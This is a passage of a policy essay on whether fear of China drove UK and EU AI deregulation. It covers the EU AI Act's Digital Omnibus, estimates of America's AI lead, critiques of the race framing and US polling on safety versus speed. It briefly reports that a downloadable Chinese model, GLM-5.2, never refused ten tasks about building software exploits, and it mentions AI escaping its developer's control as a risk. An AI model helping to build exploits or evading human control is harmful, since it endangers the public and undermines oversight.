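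Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain regulated and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, and described much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China.

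Reynolds feared that American companies would keep their best models out of Britain, which is different from arguing that British rules would help China to win. His fear has some basis, since the Security Institute depends on voluntary access to models, and officials reportedly worried that it would lose that access because of a new regulator. But most of the leading American developers still sell their models in the EU, which has had binding rules for them since August 2025. Lord Black had also pointed out in June that Google stayed in Britain after new competition rules, and responded to them by giving publishers more control over their work worldwide.

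Britain could also lose access without passing any law. The US government showed this in June 2026, when it used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to foreigners. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argued that Parliament could still set conditions for AI sold in Britain. His approach is risky because a ban on untested models would hurt British users if companies refused to comply, but the companies would lose customers too.

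### The Draghi report and the Competitiveness Compass

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, made the most influential case for lighter EU rules in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. His report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, urged Europe to close its "innovation gap" with both the United States and China.

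Draghi compared Europe mainly with the United States. After-tax income per person had grown almost twice as fast there as in the EU since 2000, and only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. Of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, about 30% had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He treated China as a more direct rival in his chapters on industries such as electric cars and solar panels, where European manufacturers faced subsidised Chinese competition.

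He blamed regulation for part of the gap in technology. The EU had about 100 laws aimed at the technology sector, and he criticised the AI Act and the privacy law GDPR for burdening small companies most. But he also blamed fragmented capital markets, expensive energy and too little investment, and thought Europe needed to invest up to €800 billion more a year. A government could accept nearly all of his analysis without changing the AI Act.

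The Commission turned much of Draghi's report into a programme, the Competitiveness Compass, on 29 January 2025. It promised to reduce reporting burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Like the report, it compared Europe with both America and China. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had announced the Compass the previous November, so its release two days after DeepSeek upset the stock markets was a coincidence.

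In Paris two weeks later, von der Leyen promised €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure, and companies said they would add €150 billion over five years. She said that Europe could "truly lead the race" in bringing AI to industry. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that competition had replaced safety as the main concern of EU leaders. But the race von der Leyen described was to apply AI in manufacturing and other industries, where Europe already has strong companies, not to build the most powerful model.

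### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On 11 February, as the Paris summit ended, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue for compensation. Because victims often can't see how a system reached its decision, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, if a victim showed that a company had broken its duties, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

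The Commission's stated reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement between the European Parliament and national governments. It did not mention China or the United States. Negotiations had made little progress in more than two years, and many companies and governments considered the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and a revised law on defective products.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that the EU was cutting AI rules to become more competitive, not because of American pressure. Vance attacked European regulation on the day of the announcement, but the Commission had already prepared its list of withdrawals. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through the Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would benefit large technology companies. He belonged to a business-friendly party and was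 not an obvious opponent of deregulation.

The revised product law remains in force, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and lets someone injured by a defective system claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It does not cover every harm the withdrawn directive might have helped with, such as losing a job opportunity because hiring software discriminated. The directive's withdrawal was the clearest loss of AI safety regulation among the European changes, because the Commission cancelled the proposal and put nothing in its place.

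### A letter against the AI Act and a code to carry it out

The AI Act was already law, but most of it would take effect in stages. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to pause its implementation for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules would harm European AI companies and make it difficult for other industries to use AI as widely as global competition required. They did not name the competitors. The next day a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause.

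A week later the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Independent experts had drafted it to help developers comply with duties that would begin on 2 August. Every developer covered by the Act must document its models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic" risks must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

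Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, though Google warned that the rules could slow Europe down. Mistral's chief executive had signed the letter asking for a pause only weeks earlier, so he evidently thought his company could operate under the rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the Act and would hold back AI in Europe.

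No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories, but the Act still applies to any that offer their models in the EU. The fourth step of the China argument, that Chinese companies escape the rules, is therefore weaker in Europe than in California, although the EU may struggle to enforce the Act against a company in China.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission reversed its position on a pause within five months. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its AI part would postpone duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Parliament and national governments reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have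 begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
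| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus left the duties for frontier developers unchanged, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks them up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also banned nudification apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. The ban began to apply this month, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators in Brussels and London were thus willing to write new AI rules quickly when the harm was obvious and the victims were identifiable.

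### Simplification or retreat

The Commission described the Omnibus as simplification, and it had a practical reason for changing the high-risk rules. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, but leaves the details to technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these standards by April 2025, but they were still working on them when it proposed the Omnibus. A company selling hiring software would have had to prove that its product was accurate enough before anyone had agreed how to measure accuracy. The Commission also expected its simplification of digital rules to save businesses billions of euros in administrative costs.

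More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the whole package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their criticism concerned privacy, but they also opposed the delay to the AI Act. The delay leaves people rejected by hiring software without the Act's protections for 16 months longer than planned. Some effects will last beyond 2027. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change them, so a later start lets companies sell more systems under the old rules.

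Missing standards are a good reason for some delay, but they don't explain the whole policy. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until Europe better understood their drawbacks, and he would probably have had that concern even if the standards had been ready. The word "simplification" fits the Liability Directive even less well, because the Commission cancelled that proposal when it could have simplified it.

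### Whom Europe feared losing to

| Step | Does the text name China or the United States? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| British AI plan, January 2025 | Both, in the foreword | Growth and influence |
| Renaming of the British institute, February 2025 | Neither | National security and crime |
| Lloyd's explanation for having no AI bill, June 2026 | Neither | Existing regulators know their sectors |
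| Reynolds's rejection of an AI law, December 2026 | Both, as the main rivals in the race | Possible loss of access to models |
| Draghi report, September 2024 | Both, mainly the United States | Weak productivity and innovation |
| Competitiveness Compass, January 2025 | Both | The same |
| Withdrawal of the Liability Directive, February 2025 | Neither | No agreement in sight |
| Companies' letter, July 2025 | Neither | Unclear and overlapping rules |
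| Digital Omnibus, November 2025 | Neither | Late standards and compliance costs |

China appears mostly in the broad strategies, alongside the United States, as an economy that is ahead or catching up. The documents that cancelled or delayed particular rules give other reasons. British ministers talked about competition with China elsewhere. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, told a defence think tank that China had poured billions into semiconductors "to catch up" (Kendall, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Her example was about how rivalry affects investment and did not address how safety rules affect a country's ability to compete.

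American pressure is a more plausible cause than fear of China, because the US tied tariffs on European goods to Europe's digital rules. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In November, days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules. The US government had also objected to the code of practice while experts were still drafting it.

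The Commission published the code anyway, and the Omnibus did not change the duties that matter most to American frontier developers. It delayed rules for high-risk systems, which also affect European manufacturers, banks and software companies. The Omnibus looks more like a response to European business than a concession to Washington, though American threats may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the law. The evidence of American influence is stronger in Britain, where ministers depended on American companies for access and reportedly delayed their bill to please Trump.

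Worries about growth are enough to explain much of the rest. Britain and the EU both had these worries before R1 was released, and in 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to soften the AI Act to protect their own companies.

The China argument probably did not drive the British or European changes, and officials rarely used it to justify them. The officials were worried about weak growth, delayed standards and their dependence on the United States. The EU also kept its binding duties for frontier models, which it would have had the most reason to drop if the China argument had persuaded it.

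## Whether the argument's premises hold

The evidence for the China argument is stronger for some of its five steps than for others. America's lead in AI is small, between four and nine months by most estimates from 2026. Chinese companies want to build AGI, though Beijing's plans concentrate on using AI throughout the economy. The weakest step is the claim that safety rules slow American companies enough to matter, since the state laws passed so far have probably set developers back days rather than months.

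### What China is trying to build

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English one. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

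Xi Jinping has used more competitive language. In 2018 he told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips and basic software, as Abiri recounts. These speeches show that Xi wants China to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers, but not that he expects whoever builds AGI first to dominate permanently.

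Chinese companies are more explicit. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. But they have much less money than their American rivals. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. The next edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, put the American figure at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

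These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat. Private investment excludes state money, and a company as large as Alibaba can pay for research out of its own revenue. Zhipu, since renamed Z.ai, may also find it easier to raise money now. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

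Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most American laboratories rely on larger models and more computing power, whereas several prominent Chinese researchers think an AI must first learn to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, part of China's apparent restraint comes from a shortage of chips and could end if the supply improved.

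### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made the best-known case against framing AI development as a race in a 2025 paper called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He accepts that American and Chinese companies compete, but he considers it a fiction that the two countries are racing towards a decisive advantage that the winner would keep. He thinks this story misrepresents what China wants and could become true, because the Chinese government may decide it has to race if it sees America racing for dominance.

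Some anecdotal evidence supports the second point. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line, which describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

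One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that governments change their minds. Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that China had not yet mobilised for AGI, but expected it to be a formidable competitor once it did. Abiri points out that Beijing deliberates in secret, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from speeches and successive drafts of rules. Transformer treats the lack of any move to centralise China's computing power as evidence that the state is not racing. This is weak evidence, because Washington has not centralised America's computing power either, and American companies are racing.

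Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, wrote in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems about right. Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the American frontier, and their government helps them for largely economic reasons. This is enough to support the modest claim that advanced AI would reach China even if America slowed down, but not the claim that Beijing is racing towards AGI to dominate the world.

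### How large the American lead is

Analysts measure the American lead in two ways. Some report the percentage difference between the scores of the best American and Chinese models. Others report how many months ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese one does now.

NIST used the second method in its analysis of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. The analysis used tasks from 16 benchmarks and gave every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. It assumed that a model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. NIST chose the values that best fitted the results and found that V4 Pro was about as able as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

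The measured gap between the models depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 97% and the best American model 100%. When both models solve nearly every problem, a gap of several months can look like a few percentage points. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, which DeepSeek could not have trained on, NIST found that the scores were 44% and 78%.

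The table compares NIST's result with other estimates. The percentages come from Stanford's AI Index, Bloomberg Intelligence, and the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Abiri cites the AI Index's figures for 2025, and Business Today (2026) cites those for 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence. The other estimates in months come from CAISI, the research group Epoch AI, and the technology journalist Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

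| Date | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| February 2025 | Stanford, in Abiri | 1.7%, down from 9.3% in January 2024 |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | NIST, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| July 2026 | CAISI, on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
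| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3% |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months |

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But in Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

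British and American government testers then found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known software flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These results, from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), cover only one field and a small number of tests.

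America's lead over China may be shrinking slowly. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. David Sacks's figure of three to six months was therefore a little low for early 2025, but he was right that the lead is small.

### What a safety rule costs in time

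People who use the China argument rarely estimate the delay they fear. For a rough calculation, suppose a law takes up 1% of a developer's work in a year and slows development in proportion. The developer would lose just under four days that year. That is about 1.5% of an eight-month lead, or 4% of the three-month lead at the bottom of Sacks's range.

For a company with 3,000 employees, 1% would mean 30 people working full time on compliance. That seems like a lot for a law like California's SB 53, which Anthropic said formalised what many developers were already doing.

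The example leaves out several things that could increase the loss. The loss recurs, so after five years it would amount to about 18 days. A state could also require a 30-day review before each release, which would keep a model from its users for a month, although the company could continue training the next one. Liability is harder to express in days, because a company that fears lawsuits might delay a model indefinitely or stop publishing its weights, which was one of Zoe Lofgren's worries about SB 1047.

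The burden also depends on how many laws there are. If all fifty states imposed separate duties that each took 1% of a developer's effort, compliance would take half of that effort, or about six months a year, which is most of the lead. But a company can use much of the same work to satisfy similar laws. If the first law took 1% and each of the other 49 added a tenth of that, the total would be 5.9%, or about three weeks a year. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is therefore serious if the laws conflict, but much weaker if states copy one another, as New York largely copied California.

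Other omissions make the estimated loss of lead time too high. If chip supply limits a laboratory's progress, hiring more lawyers and safety testers costs money but takes little time. An American delay also slows Chinese developers to some extent, because they learn from American models, so a four-day delay in America shortens the lead by less than four days. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder.

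Most of the actual measurements come from other industries. Abiri cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He also cites IBM's report that common standards for recording where data came from let it clear outside data in 58% less time. Neither example is a good guide to the effects of a frontier safety law. Dodd-Frank was a vast set of financial rules. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily, and it sells software for managing AI risks. The banking example still suggests that lawmakers should exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from most of its duties.

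### The rules Chinese companies face

According to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, China introduced comprehensive AI regulations in March 2022, before any other country. It first regulated algorithms that recommend content, then synthetic media and, in August 2023, generative AI. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and produce content that respects "core socialist values".

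China's AI rules have caused longer delays than any American safety law. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Later models usually cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. No American state requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

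Chinese companies are regulated at home, but they largely escape American statutes and still have some advantages. China's generative AI rules cover products for the public, so a laboratory can build and test a more powerful model internally without waiting for approval. The rules are mainly about political control and do little to make companies test for catastrophic accidents. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, thinks China's lenient enforcement may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

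### Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has written the fullest critique of the China argument. He calls its conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. If several countries believe this, he expects each to remove its own protections to get ahead, leaving all of them more vulnerable.

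He argues that the belief depends on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them. The first, "durable lead," is that a head start lasts. The second, confusingly named "low drag," is that rules cause so much delay that removing them makes a country meaningfully faster. The third is that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri questions whether a lead in AI would last. He points out that Chinese models caught up in 2024 even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power. Knowledge spreads when companies publish models and when researchers change jobs. Imitation also gets cheaper. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He concludes that a country that gives up safety for a lead of a few months trades lasting protection for a temporary benefit.

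Past leads may be a poor guide, however, if AI takes over most AI research, which is when the dominance doctrine expects a small lead to become permanent. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. Abiri's figures describe a period when people did the research, so they can't show whether a lead would last once AI does it. Someone who expects that change could even use the figures to support the China argument, since a lead that disappears within months is easy to lose just before it becomes decisive.

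But faster progress does not make the four-day delay a larger share of the lead. If America is eight months ahead on the calendar and loses four days, it still reaches the turning point almost eight months ahead. The delay would matter only if the two countries were within days or weeks of each other.

Abiri's case against low drag rests largely on analogies. A British scheme that lets financial start-ups test products under supervision cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But those companies were probably already stronger than average, and the scheme mostly offers help rather than imposing duties. Abiri also notes that American drug regulators cut their median review from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. This shows only that better regulation is faster than worse regulation,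 and a ten-month review would still last longer than America's whole lead in AI.

Abiri's evidence on AI itself is thin. He presents a survey of institutional investors as part of the "early data from AI-specific regulation", but the investors were discussing digital assets, mainly cryptocurrencies. He uses ERNIE Bot's six-month wait for approval to show that China regulates its companies, then uses the quicker approvals that followed to show that regulation need not delay them. Both may be true, but the first example proves that AI rules can cause a delay large enough to matter. Abiri accepts that bad regulation can be a heavy burden, and cites Dodd-Frank himself. He establishes that a rule's burden depends on its design, which is a good reason to examine each law separately rather than assume that the burden is always small.

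He is more convincing on security. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a country that races without safeguards will soon face enemies, including criminals, with the same capabilities. A model that escapes its developer's control would also endanger the winner of the race as much as the loser. But American law can do little about models made elsewhere. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building tools to exploit software flaws, and safety laws in California would not have changed that.

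### Chip sales as a test of consistency

The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, the month it published the Action Plan. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, days before he signed his order against state AI laws. According to DeepSeek, a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back more than anything else. A large sale of advanced chips eases that shortage, while a state law that requires safety reports might shorten the American lead by a few days.

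Sacks defended the sales by defining victory differently. America wins, he said, if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia give less business to China's own chipmakers. This makes sense if the contest is for customers and will last many years. His colleague Sriram Krishnan took a similar view, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But a delay of a few days matters very little in a long contest for customers. When he opposed safety rules, Sacks treated a lead of a few months as too valuable to risk, yet he was willing to risk it when Nvidia wanted to sell chips.

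OpenAI also changed its position. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told the White House that state AI laws gave Chinese companies an advantage. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, an Illinois bill similar to the laws in California and New York. If several big states agreed on the same rules, Lehane said, "you would de facto create a national standard", according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. China was still at least as strong a competitor by then. Lehane may have accepted that Congress was unlikely to act, but he probably would not have backed the bill if he thought requiring safety reports would make the US lose to China. His new position is consistent with OpenAI objecting much more to conflicts between state laws than to the duties they impose.

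### Talks with Beijing in 2026

American officials were at first hostile to cooperating with China on safety. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within days, The Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

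During Trump's visit to China in May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would establish some kind of protocol on AI safety. He said this was possible only because America was ahead. People who make the China argument treat that lead as a reason to avoid rules, but Bessent said it allowed America to negotiate them. Lehane proposed a global system of AI governance that might include China. Others were more cautious. That same week, Anthropic called for stricter export controls, and Senator Chris Coons opposed giving China access to Nvidia's best chips.

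A binding agreement would answer the complaint that Chinese companies escape the rules, because developers in both countries would have the same duties. It would also cover models like GLM-5.2, whose development no American state can regulate. Each government would need a way to verify the other's compliance, which is harder with software than with missiles. Trump has since rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, so the unequal burden his officials complain about remains.

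## What the public chose between safety rules and beating China

Most American voters did not accept the China argument when pollsters presented it to them. In national surveys from 2024 to 2026, more people chose safety rules or a careful approach than speed, even when the question mentioned falling behind China. Most also wanted the United States to lead in AI, and raising the subject of China could reduce support for rules. In one 2024 poll, the share of voters who wanted limits on AI fell from 66% to 50% after questions about Chinese leadership in AI.

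### Safety or speed

The best-known result comes from a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with rivals such as China. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

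The wording probably increased support for the rules. It combined AI safety with data security, which few people oppose, and referred to maintaining rules when the United States had hardly any AI safety rules to maintain. It also didn't mention China, so people could choose slower development without thinking about who might get ahead.

Fox News did mention China in its poll of 1,001 registered voters, which a Democratic firm and a Republican firm conducted on 12–15 December 2025, starting the day after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage risks to the country, while two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of "countries like China". But a careful approach need not mean regulation. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry,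 and about one in ten said nobody should regulate it.

The polling firm Change Research came closest to testing the China argument. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might cause America to lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still chose the rules. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Republican support may have been weaker than in March 2025, when majorities in every party preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Any drop may have occurred because the newer question named China, or because Trump had spent much of the year attacking state AI laws.

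### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Surveys that cover only leadership give a different impression. In spring 2025 the think tank RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. Of these, 72% answered 6 or higher, and 37% chose 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China led, 72% again answered 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public appeared to consider winning the race "a top national priority", but the survey can't show that because respondents didn't have to rank AI leadership against anything else.

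In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development. At least 59% must therefore have given both answers. These answers conflict only if rules slow American companies enough to lose the lead, and the state laws passed so far probably don't slow them that much.

Some people also want America to lead in AI without feeling strongly about it. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, although technical estimates show the United States ahead. A warning that rules will make America lose its lead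 is less persuasive to people who think it already has.

For many voters, competition with China is a reason to restrict AI companies. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, 71% said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage mattered more in AI policy than giving developers freedom to innovate, while 17% said the opposite. Voters also supported export controls on AI software and hardware by 64% to 16%, and compulsory cybersecurity protections at AI companies by 70% to 14%. These voters accept that the US is in a race with China, but they support policies that the companies using the China argument would mostly dislike.

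### What happens when a question names China

The clearest evidence that mentioning China changes people's answers comes from a May 2024 poll in which pollsters asked the same question twice. The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company, surveyed 2,000 registered voters for America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). They first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development".

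Next, the pollsters told respondents that slowing American AI could make China and its Communist Party the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. 43% chose China taking the lead, and 36% chose rapid development at home. The pollsters then asked whether people trusted the party to keep an agreement limiting AI, and repeated their first question. Support for limits had fallen by 16 points, and support for speed had risen from 19% to 33%. Democrats' answers shifted almost as much as Republicans'.

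The poll may overstate the effect of the China argument. Everyone in the sample answered the China questions, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have guessed which answer the pollsters were leading them towards. The pollsters also offered no rebuttal to the claim that a slowdown would help China. Respondents still favored limits by 17 points. America's New Majority Project said the Chinese threat could "soften support" for restrictions, but that rapid development was "still a minority position".

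The table compares this poll with others that offered a similar choice. One is a second Fox News poll, of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Another is a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development.

| Poll and subject | Rival mentioned | For rules or caution | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
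|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall, 2025: safety rules or speed | None | 80% | 9% | 88% | 79% |
| Fox News, in Balara, May 2026: public interest or innovation | None | 80% | 19% | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: guardrails or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: safety review or opportunity | "Foreign competitors" | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
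| Fox News, in Balara, December 2025: care or speed | "Countries like China" | About 80% | About 20% | Majority | Majority |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: shared international standards | "Adversaries like China" | 55% | 26% | 55% | 49% |
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME, June 2024: restrictions or outpacing China | China | 50% | 23% | Not reported | Not reported |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first time | None | 66% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
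| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, second time | China, in the questions between | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Support for caution was usually lower when a question mentioned a rival, but the questions also differed in other ways. The question on shared standards included a warning about foreign influence over American companies as well as one about China. In the 2024 question, the cautious choice was to use America's lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, which is far more ambitious than a testing law. The two Fox News questions are more alike, and mentioning China made no visible difference to the answers.

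The AI Policy Institute's widest margin, 78% to 8%, partly reflects how the question was worded. The institute described guardrails that would prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, and mentioned no drawbacks. Yet the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says most of its policy questions set each option "against its strongest objection". The report lists losing ground to China among the objections to regulation, but only the question about international standards gave China as a reason to say no.

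### Polls by campaign groups

Other sponsors had an interest in the answers too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, paid for a poll in which guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. Comparing how popular two ideas are does not show which one people would give up.

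Mentioning children in a poll question can change the answers as much as mentioning China can. Common Sense Media, which campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws, sponsored a poll of 1,022 voters in May 2025. Nearly three in five opposed the moratorium, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, opposition reached 70% on a question that mentioned online dangers to children. Asked specifically about protecting children's safety and privacy, 81% said Congress should leave state laws alone.

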